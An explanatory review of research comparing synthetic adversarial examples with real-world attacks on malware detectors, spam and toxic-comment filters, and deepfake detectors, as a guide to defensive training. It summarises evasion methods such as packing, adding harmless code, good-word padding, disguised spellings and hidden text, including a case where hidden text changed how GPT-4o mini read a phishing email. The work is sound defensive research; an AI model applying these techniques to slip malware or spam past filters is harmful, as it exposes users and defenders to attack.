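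The malware attacks differed on both measures. The feature-space attacks had a cosine of 0.39 with AIMED and an average aggressiveness of 0.01 to 0.02, against 42.26 for AIMED. The real variants therefore lay far outside the small area that training had covered around each file, and in a different direction. A few extreme files may account for much of AIMED's average. The paper's table lists a standard deviation of 629 for MoEvA2 and 0 for AIMED, but the two entries are probably swapped, because an attack that averages 0.02 can't vary that much over a few thousand files.

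The measures explain the other two cases less well. The text attacks had cosines of about 0.9 and nearly equal aggressiveness, yet training on misspellings gave only partial protection. The botnet attacks had similar cosines, and FENCE was about four times as aggressive as PGD on two of the three botnets, yet training on PGD examples gave complete protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues point to other differences. PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the bytes sent through one network port, so training on either attack could teach the model not to rely on it. The misspelling attacks clustered in a few places, while TextFooler's were more spread out. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the results, and three domains are too few to test them.

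A developer also needs some realistic attacks to calculate either measure. A few dozen captured attacks might be enough to show that a synthetic set misrepresents real attacks, even if that is too few to train on.

Programs generated all of the "realistic" attacks in this study, so those attacks are synthetic too. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that training on attacks from TextFooler, a program that swaps synonyms, helped against another program of the same kind. Sinha and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on the first new round of attacks that people wrote. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and models differed. TextFooler's sentences are well formed, but people who try to fool a model do more than swap synonyms.

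### Newer tests on malware detectors

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, ran a similar comparison on Windows malware from 2024. Their detector turns each file into an image and is retrained every month to keep up with new malware. They attacked it with PGD, which slightly alters pixels all over the image, and with MalGuise, which reroutes some of a program's function calls through added code that doesn't change what the program does. Attack success rate is the share of previously detected files that got past the detector after the attack.

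PGD succeeded every time against the undefended detector, while MalGuise succeeded 13 per cent of the time. Training on MalGuise variants of recent malware cut MalGuise's success rate to 5 per cent but left PGD's at 100 per cent. Training on PGD examples greatly reduced PGD's success rate, to about 3 per cent in the best case at the weaker of two noise levels. But it didn't consistently protect against MalGuise, which in many settings succeeded as often as before or more often.

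The failure to stop PGD is probably harmless, because an image with noise all over it would correspond to a program with bytes altered throughout, which would almost certainly not run. The opposite failure is more serious, because a developer who tested only with PGD would see a large improvement and still be exposed to working malware. However, the 13 per cent starting rate left little room for improvement on MalGuise. MalGuise succeeded over 90 per cent of the time against an older detector that reads raw bytes, so how dangerous it is depends heavily on the detector.

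Training a detector on realistic examples doesn't guarantee protection from other realistic attacks. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program by trial and error to choose which pieces of harmless code to add to Android malware and when to submit the result to a detector. They also hardened detectors by training them on examples from either REPLICANT or an older attack called APG, which draws on the same stock of harmless code and picks each piece by its effect on the detector's score. Hardening on REPLICANT kept both attacks' success rates below 17 per cent. Hardening on APG left the detector over five times more vulnerable to REPLICANT. McFadden and colleagues think REPLICANT works better for training because it collects many variants of each file while learning, so the detector doesn't just adapt to one way of evading it.

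The protection also shrank as attackers gained code pieces that the defender had not used in training. Training on one set of working malware files with added harmless code can therefore do little against another set of the same kind. A coverage figure that grouped both sets as "malware with added harmless code" would hide this difference.

Much of REPLICANT's success comes from its stock of harmless code rather than from how it selects from that stock. With up to 20 submissions per file and no information except the detector's verdict, it got 78.8 per cent of files past seven detectors on average, compared with 59.4 per cent for a version that chose code at random. A criminal with a library of harmless code could therefore achieve most of that evasion rate without training anything.

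In both studies, the researchers attacked only malware that all the compared detectors had already caught. This makes the comparison fair, but it left Li and colleagues with only 54 files in one month and at the strictest setting. It also excludes malware that evades a detector without the use of a generator.

### Files that every antivirus product missed

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) includes files of that kind. The dataset contains more than 3.2 million files that people first submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products, between September 2023 and December 2024. Its challenge set consists of 6,315 files that no product flagged at first but that at least five unrelated products flagged when VirusTotal scanned them again 30 or more days later.

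They trained a standard classifier on a year of ordinary files and tested it on the next 12 weeks. They then replaced the malware in the test with the challenge set and kept the harmless files. ROC AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.954, and average precision (PR AUC) fell from 0.997 to 0.572. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malware, and PR AUC averages it over the range of thresholds.

The second drop looks much worse partly because the challenge test contains so little malware. The ordinary test has 303,000 malicious and 303,000 harmless files. At a threshold that flags 1 per cent of harmless files, the classifier raises 3,030 false alarms and catches 94.5 per cent of the malware, so about 99 per cent of its alarms are correct. If it also caught 94.5 per cent of the challenge set, it would detect only 5,966 malicious files alongside the same 3,030 false alarms, and precision would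 fall to 66 per cent even though the classifier was no worse at recognising malware.

Imbalance can't explain the whole drop. Joyce and colleagues ran another test with 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data. (A family is a group of related programs, often from the same authors.) Malware made up 0.9 per cent of the new-family test and 2 per cent of the challenge test, so imbalance should have lowered precision more in the new-family test, yet its PR AUC was 0.899. The files that antivirus products had missed were therefore much harder to detect than files from new families.

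ROC AUC doesn't depend on the ratio of malicious to harmless files, but its drop is easy to underestimate. The chance that a random malicious file looks less suspicious than a random harmless one rose about fifteenfold, from 0.3 to 4.6 per cent. The drop also varied by file type, as the table shows for classifiers that Joyce and colleagues trained separately on each type.

| File type | Ordinary malware | Challenge set |
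|---|---|---|
| Windows, 32-bit | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| Windows, 64-bit | 0.999 | 0.950 |
| Windows, .NET | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| Android apps | 0.987 | 0.910 |
| Linux programs | 0.993 | 0.931 |
| PDF documents | 0.991 | 0.907 |

These results may overstate the classifier's performance. Joyce and colleagues drew the challenge set from the whole collection period, including the year used for training, and removed near-duplicates only within the same week. The classifier could therefore have learned from later relatives of a challenge file, which were not available to an antivirus product scanning that file on its first day.

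Some of the challenge files may also have gone undetected because they were new, not because anyone designed them to evade detection. But they are attacks from the wild that got past working products, which no generated set can provide.

### Malware that nobody has flagged

Even the challenge set includes only malware that somebody eventually detected. Joyce and colleagues label a file harmless if no product flags it on the later scan, and discard files whose status remains unclear. This observation bias in the labels means that a program that evaded every product for months would count as harmless, and a classifier that correctly flagged it would be scored as raising a false alarm.

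Some malware files go undetected by antivirus products. In *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 8,172 Android malware files from security analysts' published reports, without relying on antivirus verdicts. On average, about 21 products flagged each file in the Gigabud family, but some Gigabud files had no detections. Those files would have counted as harmless under the EMBER2024 rules.

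The test on new families may be too easy, because some of EMBER2024's "new" families could be old ones under another name. EMBER2024 takes its family names from ClarAVy, a tool that combines the names antivirus products assign. Bai and colleagues found that, on Android malware, ClarAVy and a similar tool agreed with each other but contradicted the analysts on 25 per cent of the files both tools had named. Most EMBER2024 files are Windows programs, though, and the error rate there may differ.

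### Generated malware datasets

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used five generators to produce about 78,000 altered Windows programs for other researchers to train and test on. The generators add harmless content, rename parts of the file, remove signatures or compress the program. After alteration, 98.4 per cent of the files that the target detector had originally caught evaded it in one part of the dataset, and 92.2 per cent did in the other.

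These rates are little guide to how well current defences work. The generators targeted a detector trained on the 2018 version of EMBER, which caught only 42 per cent of the unaltered malware used to make the first part of the dataset. The EMBER2024 detector caught 98 per cent of the same files. Košťál and Jureček report that none of their generators seemed able to evade advanced classifiers "within reasonable time and space constraints", and most of the leading antivirus products also resisted well. For each original file, they generally kept the variant that the old detector scored as least suspicious, so the dataset favours variants that evade that detector.

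The researchers also didn't check whether the altered programs still worked. The generators are designed to preserve function but sometimes fail, so an unknown share of the dataset may be broken files that no attacker could use. One generator, Pesidious, returned the same output for different inputs 2,475 times and an unchanged file 502 times. The researchers removed these cases, but a count of generated files can exaggerate the variety in a synthetic set.

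Optimising malware against a substitute detector may work less well against other products than changing it at random. Košťál and Jureček cite tests of two generators by their developers. In one, a program that had learned to evade EMBER got past commercial antivirus products 2.3 per cent of the time, while random changes did so 11.7 per cent of the time. In the other, 54 of 65 products flagged an average malware file before any changes, 26 flagged it after the trained program had altered it, and 16 flagged it after random changes. The trained programs had probably learned weaknesses specific to one detector. Random changes could therefore be the better synthetic attack for a developer testing a different product.

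Adding the altered files to the training data with the correct label still made a new classifier better at catching other altered files from the same dataset. But when altered files falsely labelled harmless made up 0.5 per cent of the training data, the share of altered files that evaded the classifier rose from 26 to 93 per cent, while its performance on ordinary malware barely changed. Developers who use a detector to label new files run this risk whenever an attack gets past it. Waiting a month or more before labelling, as Joyce and colleagues did, lowers the risk but leaves the classifier out of date.

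Košťál and Jureček tested the retrained classifiers on ordinary malware and generated variants, but not on real malware chosen because it had evaded antivirus products. A more informative experiment would add the variants to a classifier's training data and measure whether it then detected more of the EMBER2024 challenge set. That would show whether training on generated malware helps a classifier detect files that evaded real products, which a high evasion rate can't show.

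### How malware authors avoid detection

Both generated and real malware use packing. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and restores it only when it runs, so the stored file exposes little of the original code to a scanner. Joyce and colleagues identified a packer in 99,235 files, about 6 per cent of the malware in EMBER2024. The true share is probably higher because the labels depend on what antivirus products report. Several of the generators that Košťál and Jureček used can pack files, and the developers of an earlier generator found that packing was their most consistently effective change. Legitimate companies also pack software to save space or protect their code, so a packed file is not always an attempt at evasion.

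Some attackers use droppers, which are programs that install other malware, to keep the most suspicious code out of the first file that a victim receives. These generators can't reproduce that method from an ordinary malicious program, because they alter one file at a time and can't split a program in two. They can only modify an existing dropper. Droppers make up at least 4.5 per cent of the AndroTruth collection, but this is only a rough guide to how common they are in general, because analysts choose which malware to write about and ten families account for over half the collection.

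Neither EMBER2024 nor AndroTruth can be used to calculate coverage for each evasion method. EMBER2024 has labels for behaviour, packers, exploited weaknesses and the groups behind an attack, but a packed file in the challenge set may have escaped detection for some reason other than packing. To find out why a file escaped, someone would have to undo each suspected evasion and scan the file again.

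The datasets also don't record whether a program's author used a language model to rewrite it, so they can't be used to estimate how common this is. Most generators choose from a fixed list of changes and leave the original instructions largely intact, whereas a language model with access to the source code could restructure the whole program and keep its behaviour. In Pierazzi and colleagues' terms, this would enlarge the set of available transformations. McFadden and colleagues found that hardening lost some of its effect even when attackers only gained new pieces of code to add, so a defence trained on today's generators might work poorly against rewritten programs.

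Defenders can also use models to generate rewritten attacks. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) does this for text, which is easier to rewrite than malware because a paraphrase doesn't have to run as code. It calls feature-space attacks "very crude proxies" for real rewording, and has a language model paraphrase the malicious passages instead. An attacker could at least send these paraphrases, but they reflect how one model rewords text and may differ from what attackers write.

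## How people disguise spam and abusive text

A spammer who rewrites a message only has to keep it readable and persuasive. Programs that generate text attacks can usually change only a limited amount of the original. Researchers need this limit to be sure of the altered text's correct label, but it excludes much of the rewriting that spammers and abusive commenters do.

### Why programs make small edits

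A typical text attack starts with a message x that a classifier f labels correctly, and searches for a new message x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and D(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here D measures how much the text has changed, and ε is the largest change allowed. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains that this limit is used in place of human judges, who would be too slow and expensive to consult about every example. Earlier attacks measured visible changes, for instance with Levenshtein distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Newer attacks try to measure the change in meaning.

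The limit on edit size also lets the program assume that the original label still applies, so nobody has to check it. The label matters because if a program turns "I loved this film" into "I hated this film", a classifier that switches from positive to negative is correct. But the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the meaning survives. Deleting one letter from "dumb" gives "dub", which means something else, while adding four more i's to "dirty" leaves it readable.

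People who write spam or abuse already know what they mean, so they can rewrite a message from scratch. They can also copy one that worked for somebody else. Sinha and colleagues point out that synthetic text attacks leave out both large edits and learning from other attackers.

### Adding harmless words to spam

Early research on spam had no such limit. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied a trick that spammers were already using, which was to pad a message with words typical of legitimate email. They tested it on two common kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. Both add up a weight for each word and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. In naive Bayes, the weight of a word is

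log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

A word that is more common in legitimate mail than in spam has a negative weight and makes a message look safer. Lowd and Meek trained their filters on about 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10 per cent of legitimate mail. They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through.

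The number of words a spammer needs depends on how the spammer chooses them.

| Source of added words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Makes detection more likely | Makes detection more likely |
| The most common English words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |

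The ranges cover four collections of English text, including news articles and transcribed speech. Random words backfired because spammers had used so many of them that an unusual word had become a sign of spam. A researcher who generated attacks with random words in 2005 would have been testing a method that spammers had already made ineffective through overuse.

A spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed to add only about 30 words to get a blocked message through. To find them, the spammer tests each dictionary word separately by adding it to a message that the filter only just blocks. The maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary use, but its more extreme weights left it more exposed to this attack. The single word most helpful to the spammer supplied 63 per cent of what the median blocked message needed to get through, compared with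 13 per cent for naive Bayes. In preliminary tests, frequent retraining reduced the problem.

Lowd and Meek modelled these synthetic attacks on something spammers did. Adding 112 words would exceed almost any limit on edit size, but the message is still obviously spam because the sales pitch hasn't changed.

Some newer detectors have the same weakness. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) trained detectors based on GPT-2 and BERT, two small language models from 2018 and 2019. The detectors missed only about 1 per cent of the spam in a collection of Enron emails, but they missed all of it when the attacker put a few well-chosen words or sentences at the start of each message. The same additions were less effective further down. The paper attributes this to early words affecting how the model interprets later ones. That explanation fits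 GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, better than BERT, which processes the whole text at once.

### Misspellings that people invent

People who post abuse often disguise single words to get them past a moderation filter. For *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from 18 million texts, including social media posts, news comments and search queries. They used a modified version of an old method for indexing surnames to group words that sound alike, then kept those within a set edit distance of each other. People stretched words by repeating letters, split them with hyphens, replaced letters with symbols and capitalised part of a word to bring out a second meaning. The researchers found no fixed set of rules that would generate all of these.

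They then checked how many of the misspellings that attack programs produce appear in real comments. For Reddit, they used five common offensive words and counted a misspelling if at least 50 people had used it. For news sites, they used over 3,000 offensive words and searched 34 million comments. Their own program, ANTHRO, draws its misspellings from the collection.

| Program | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
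|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (11,000 of 152,000) |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% (25 of 19,000) |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of 19,000) |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (16,000 of 29,000) |

DeepWordBug, the misspelling program that gave only partial protection in the text experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues, produces text that people hardly ever write.

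The percentages measure how much of each program's output is realistic, not how many of the real disguises it covers. A program that produced only one common misspelling would score 100 per cent but miss every other disguise. The raw counts are more useful to a defender. TextBugger produced about 11,000 misspellings that people had used in news comments and ANTHRO about 16,000, so TextBugger found over two-thirds as many real disguises despite its much lower percentage. Its other 141,000 misspellings are mostly useless, although people may use some of them later. Neither the percentages nor the counts reflect how often people use each spelling.

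Le and colleagues also tested how well each program could get toxic comments past a classifier by replacing words. The success rate is the share of correctly flagged comments that got through after these changes. VIPER, which adds accents to letters, succeeded almost every time against one classifier, RoBERTa, but a simple tool that strips accents cut this to between 5 and 17 per cent. When that tool was combined with a tool for look-alike characters and a spelling corrector, TextBugger still succeeded 66 per cent of the time on average and ANTHRO 74 per cent. A version that used misspellings from both programs reached 87 per cent.

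The combined version also did best against two defences the researchers built for this purpose. One was a BERT classifier trained on disguises from a separate set of news comments. The other ignored spelling and classified words by their sound. The table gives attack success rates on one set of toxic comments.

| Classifier | Human disguises only | Human disguises and TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 72% | 82% |
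| BERT trained on human disguises | 41% | 72% |
| Classifier that uses sound | 14% | 86% |

Training only on text that people had already written left models poorly protected against program-generated typos, which anyone can copy. A defender would do better to train on both.

ANTHRO's attacks are still synthetic, because a program decides which words to replace and keeps trying until the classifier fails. Somebody posting a comment may get no feedback, and may have changed the spelling for emphasis or as a joke. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of such spellings, therefore calls them "perturbations" and reserves the term "adversarial" for text that makes a model fail. Le and colleagues found that spellings people had used did much less damage when inserted at random. With half of each sentence disguised this way, the precision of Perspective API, a service that publishers use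 to detect toxic comments, fell from 0.95 to 0.82, compared with 0.12 when the words were chosen to defeat it.

*NoisyHate* (Ye and Le, 2023) introduced a test set of disguised comments taken from social platforms, and found that disguises written by people could still fool BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective API.

### Synthetic typos in Gmail's spam filter

Synthetic typos seem to have helped at least one large filter. In *RETVec*, Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a component that converts words into numbers before a classifier reads them. They trained it on words from 157 languages, using 16 misspelled copies and four clean copies of each word. To make the misspellings, they added up to four random typos per word, drawn from 22 kinds. The component learned to give a word and its misspellings similar numbers, so that a classifier would treat them alike.

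Google (2023) reported that putting this component into Gmail's spam filter improved the detection rate by 38 per cent and lowered the false positive rate by 19.4 per cent, but did not give the original detection rate. If 38 per cent is a relative increase, the old filter caught at most 72 per cent of the spam in the comparison, which suggests that the messages tested were difficult ones.

Training on typos was only one of the changes. The new component can also read any character in any alphabet, whereas many older ones rely on a fixed vocabulary and fail to recognise a word that contains an unfamiliar symbol. That change alone could help against look-alike characters. But the training probably contributed too, because in laboratory tests the component resisted attacks better with the part trained on typos than with the character reader alone. Recognising a misspelled word is a narrower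 task than recognising a rewritten message, and random typos may be realistic enough for it.

### Learning to imitate human attackers

Sinha and colleagues' 2023 experiment on sentence pairs dealt with the harder problem of attacks that people write freely. The classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Both of the generators that improved the classifier had learned from the 16,900 attacks that crowd workers wrote in round one.

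Direct imitation is the simpler method. Sinha and colleagues trained T5, a text-generating model, to reproduce the sentence a crowd worker had written for a given premise and correct label. It could then write new sentences in the same style. T5 was about as good at the task as BERT-Large, the classifier they wanted to protect, so any improvement would come from the attacks and not from a more capable model.

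New sentences have no guaranteed label, however. A generator asked for a contradiction may write something that merely sounds like one. The other method, imitation with controlled exploration, tries to prevent this with a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations and estimates whether the sentence so far fits the intended label. Before choosing each new token (a word or part of a word), the system adjusts the generator in ten small steps to reduce

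label loss + λ × reconstruction loss

The label loss is high when the small classifier predicts the wrong label. The reconstruction loss is high when the text differs from the human attack that the generator started with, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. The generator mostly recombined phrases. For example, it combined an attack about a county's growing population with another about a mountain resort to make a sentence about the resort's growing population.

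The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the three rounds of human attacks. Every classifier had already trained on round one. "Ordinary examples" means the generator learned from standard sentence pairs, which were not written to fool a model.

| Added training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
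| CT-GAN | 26.8 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Direct imitation of ordinary examples | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| Controlled exploration from ordinary examples | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| Direct imitation of human attacks | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Controlled exploration from human attacks | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that generators which don't learn the pattern of human attacks make a classifier less robust. That holds for round one, where all five of these generators lowered accuracy by 9 to 21 points, and for four of the five on round two. On round three, they made no difference or helped slightly. TextFooler, BERT-Attack and CT-GAN started from the human attacks but altered them instead of learning how people wrote them.

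Guessing among three labels would be right about a third of the time, so most of the figures for rounds two and three are no better than guessing. Only the classifiers trained on imitated human attacks did clearly better, and they still got more than half of the examples wrong.

The results for hate speech were weaker. Sinha and colleagues generated attacks from round two of a similar contest and measured AUC. Direct imitation raised AUC on round two from 0.76 to 0.84 but slightly lowered it on rounds three and four. Controlled exploration raised AUC from 0.78 to 0.80 on round three and from 0.77 to 0.79 on round four. These gains are about as large as the standard errors, so they could be due to chance. The evidence that imitation protects against later human attacks therefore comes mainly from the sentence-pair task.

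### Measures that did not predict usefulness

Researchers also judge an attack generator by how many of its examples have the correct label, but this measure proved no more reliable than similarity or success rate. Sinha and colleagues checked the labels of 100 examples from each generator by hand. They calculated success rates only from the correctly labeled examples, against the classifier trained on round one.

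| Generator | Correct labels | Attack success rate | Change in round-two accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 98% | −4.6 points |
| Direct imitation | 39% | 87% | +6.6 points |
| Controlled exploration | 78% | 88% | +10.9 points |

Direct imitation improved the classifier even though most of its labels were wrong. TextFooler was less useful, although more of its labels were correct. It makes small edits to preserve the labels, but nearly half of its labels were still wrong. Sinha and colleagues call these findings surprising and leave the explanation to later work.

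The results from three generators show that none of these measures reliably predicts whether a generator will help, but the measures may still be useful. Controlled exploration, for example, had the most accurate labels and also gave the best protection in round two. A developer could still use label checks to discard bad examples, but would need to test the retrained classifier on human attacks to know whether the generator had helped.

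The number of human attacks used to train the generator also mattered. With about 1,000, a direct-imitation generator raised the classifier's accuracy on both later rounds to around 36 per cent, but with 500 it lowered accuracy on round two. The classifier itself had trained on all 16,900 attacks in every case, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a developer had only 1,000 in total. The added training also made the classifier less accurate on ordinary sentence pairs.

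All the human attackers in this experiment were crowd workers who were following instructions and had nothing to gain from a wrong answer. They had written the examples in the later rounds against RoBERTa models, not the retrained classifiers.

### Fresh attackers against a retrained model

In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested retrained models against new human attackers on a different task. Crowd workers tried to write questions about Wikipedia passages that the model would answer incorrectly.

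The generator learned from 10,000 ordinary questions and a collection that people had written to fool earlier models. To settle the labels, the researchers had six copies of a question-answering model answer each generated question. They kept the intended answer if at least five copies agreed with it, replaced it if at least two agreed on another, and otherwise discarded the question. This let the generator write entirely new questions, with no limit on edit size.

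Bartolo and colleagues then randomly assigned new crowd workers to one of four models. Workers received $0.20 per question and another $0.50 for each one that fooled the model. The error rate is the share of a worker's questions that fooled the model, averaged over workers.

| Training data | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 20.7% |
| Ordinary and human adversarial questions | 17.6% |
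| The same, plus 314,811 synthetic questions | 8.8% |
| The same, plus another 1.5 million synthetic questions | 12.3% |

Adding synthetic questions halved the error rate, a larger improvement than the human adversarial questions had made. This is good evidence that training on synthetic attacks can protect a model against human attackers, at least for a while. But no worker could submit more than 50 questions, so nobody had long to study a model's weaknesses.

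The experiment doesn't contradict Sinha and colleagues, because this generator had also learned from human attacks. Synthetic questions were a weaker substitute when used alone. On one set of human adversarial questions, a model trained only on synthetic questions scored 44.1, compared with 65.3 for one trained on human questions, on a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Filtering and a larger set reduced the gap to 6.6 points. Adding 1.5 million questions barely changed scores on the existing test sets, so those tests would have given a developer no reason to prefer the smaller set. However, the new workers beat the model trained on the larger set more often.

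### Hidden text in current spam

Spammers still add harmless words, but they now hide them from the reader, for example with formatting code that makes text transparent, shrinks it to nothing or moves it off the screen. The recipient sees only the sales pitch, but a filter that processes the message's source also processes the hidden text. Cisco's security research group, Talos, tracked this practice from March 2024 to July 2025. It found invisible characters between the letters of brand names, irrelevant paragraphs, and hidden words in foreign languages. In one case, hidden French words led Microsoft's filter to misidentify the language of an English phishing email.

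Cisco Talos reports that concealed content is far more common in spam than in legitimate email. The comparison used messages from about a month in 2025 that customers had reclassified, so it over-represents mail that the filter got wrong. Legitimate senders also hide tracking images and alternative layouts for small screens, so a filter that blocked every message with hidden content would block legitimate mail too.

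Hidden text can mislead language models too. When Cisco Talos gave GPT-4o mini the full source of a phishing email, a small hidden addition changed how the model interpreted the email, from a request for action to an attempt to schedule a meeting. This is a single example with a small, now old model.

Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) described a spam campaign offering fake shopping rewards. Barracuda, which sells email security, had detected more than a million of these messages since April. They contained hidden stories and project notes, and the spammers layered several hiding methods so that the text would stay invisible if one failed. The messages all belong to the same retail-themed attack, so they are weak evidence of how many spammers use the technique.

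Lowd and Meek simulated this attack in 2005, apart from the hiding. Their synthetic messages covered this kind of attack two decades in advance, but a filter trained on them would still have to deal with new filler words. Barracuda thinks language models have made this harder, because a spammer can give every message a different, natural-sounding story at almost no cost.

A filter could avoid much of the problem by displaying the message as an email program would and classifying only what the recipient sees. This works for any filler text, including text that no generator has produced. It would not help with words in an image, which a text filter can't read. Cisco Talos suggests examining a message's appearance partly for this reason, but gives no figures for how much spam uses images or look-alike characters.

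### Spam written by language models

Spammers also use language models to write the visible part of the message. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimated how often this happens, using emails that Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They assumed that people wrote all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they could calculate a detector's false-positive rate from the share of those emails it attributed to a model.

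By April 2025, language models had written at least 51 per cent of the spam that Barracuda caught. They had written only 14 per cent of the business email compromise messages it caught, in which an attacker typically asks a senior employee to transfer money. The share among missed messages could be higher if better writing helps spam get through.

The models seem to have changed the writing more than the tactics. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the generated messages were more formal and had fewer mistakes than human-written ones, but were no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of the same message, apparently sent to find out which wording got past filters and attracted more clicks. In *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Shein (2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, saw no cause for worry as long as generated spam remained text.

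Defenders make test messages in much the same way. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) used language models to turn real emails into 23,100 variants with different lengths and names. A spammer who used the same model on the same email might produce indistinguishable messages. The spammer's messages would still count as attacks in the wild and the researchers' as synthetic, because the distinction depends on their purpose.

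A filter can't treat machine-written text as a sign of spam or payment fraud. One that blocked every machine-written message would have caught about half of the spam in April 2025 and one in seven of the payment frauds, but it would also have blocked any legitimate email drafted with a chatbot. A developer could accidentally build such a filter by training it on generated spam and human-written legitimate mail. Toth and colleagues reduce this risk by generating legitimate messages as well.

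Even with the same generator, the two sets of messages can differ in their proportions, because spammers keep the versions that work. If Q(s) is the share of kind s in the model's output and r(s) is the chance that such a message gets through, then its share of the spam that reaches people is

P(s) = Q(s) × r(s) / Σₖ Q(k) × r(k)

where k runs over all the kinds. Suppose 99.5 per cent of the output is of a common kind that gets through 1 per cent of the time, and 0.5 per cent is of a rare kind that gets through half the time. The rare kind then makes up 20 per cent of the spam that arrives. A defender who used the model's output unselected, and required a kind to make up at least 1 per cent of the set, would have 80 per cent coverage despite using exactly the same generator as the spammer.

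The defender can close part of this gap by running the variants through several filters and keeping those that pass. Finding out which ones persuade people to click is harder, because the defender usually lacks the spammer's data on clicks.

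## Laboratory deepfakes and the deepfakes that circulate online

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording in which AI has invented or altered what a person appears to do or say. This section distinguishes laboratory fakes, which researchers make for a dataset, from circulated fakes, which other people post or send for their own purposes. Both are synthetic media, so the word "synthetic" can't distinguish them. Laboratory fakes correspond to the synthetic attacks in malware and spam research.

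Researchers and real adversaries can use the same software to make deepfakes, as with spam. Their deepfakes still differ because researchers choose different tools, people and scenes, and because a fake that circulates online has usually passed through editing apps and social platforms before anyone checks it.

### Open detectors on circulated fakes

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) assembled a test set from media that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. Most of it came through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit site where journalists and fact-checkers, and later the general public, could have suspicious files checked. The set also includes posts that Community Notes, the crowd-sourced fact-checking system on X, had marked as manipulated. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. About half of the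 videos and 61 per cent of the images are fake, and the rest are genuine.

They ran published open-source detectors on this material and compared the results with the detectors' scores on their original test data. On average, AUC fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. A perfect detector that dropped to random guessing would lose 50 per cent, so these falls leave little ability to tell real from fake. (The AUCs listed for the three main video detectors imply a smaller fall, of about 41 per cent.)

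| Medium | Open detectors, original tests | Open detectors, circulated media | Best open detector after training on circulated media | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.50 to 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.43 to 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The fourth column shows how each open detector performed on 40 per cent of the collection after further training on the other 60 per cent. With this training, the best open video and audio detectors performed as well as commercial products.

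No detector reached 90 per cent accuracy. Chandra and colleagues treat that figure as the minimum a human analyst would achieve, because their labellers disagreed on fewer than 10 per cent of the files they checked twice. But labellers can agree on a wrong answer. They could also look up where a clip came from, while the detectors had only the file.

### Old tools and few tools

Many laboratory datasets contain fakes made with programs that have since been replaced. FaceForensics++, a standard training set for face-swap detectors, dates from 2019. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, estimate that 82 per cent of existing datasets rely on techniques more than three years old.

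The effect is clearest for video from diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise and now power most video generators. Two of the detectors Chandra and colleagues tested were on average 21 per cent less accurate on clips that appeared to come from such models. After training on the collection, which includes other diffusion videos, the difference shrank to 5 per cent. Training on a few hundred examples could therefore remove most of this weakness.

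The gap between laboratory deepfakes and those that circulate online returns as new tools appear. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe a detector that their company, BitMind, keeps retraining. It draws on an open competition that pays some participants to build detectors and others to generate fakes that evade them. On images from recent generators, the AUC rose from 0.842 for the November 2025 version to 0.902 for the April 2026 version. On video, it rose from 0.864 to 0.936. The November version had never seen these generators' output, whereas the April version had trained on other fakes from the same families, so the comparison measures the benefit of retraining on newer fakes, not the ability to handle unknown tools.

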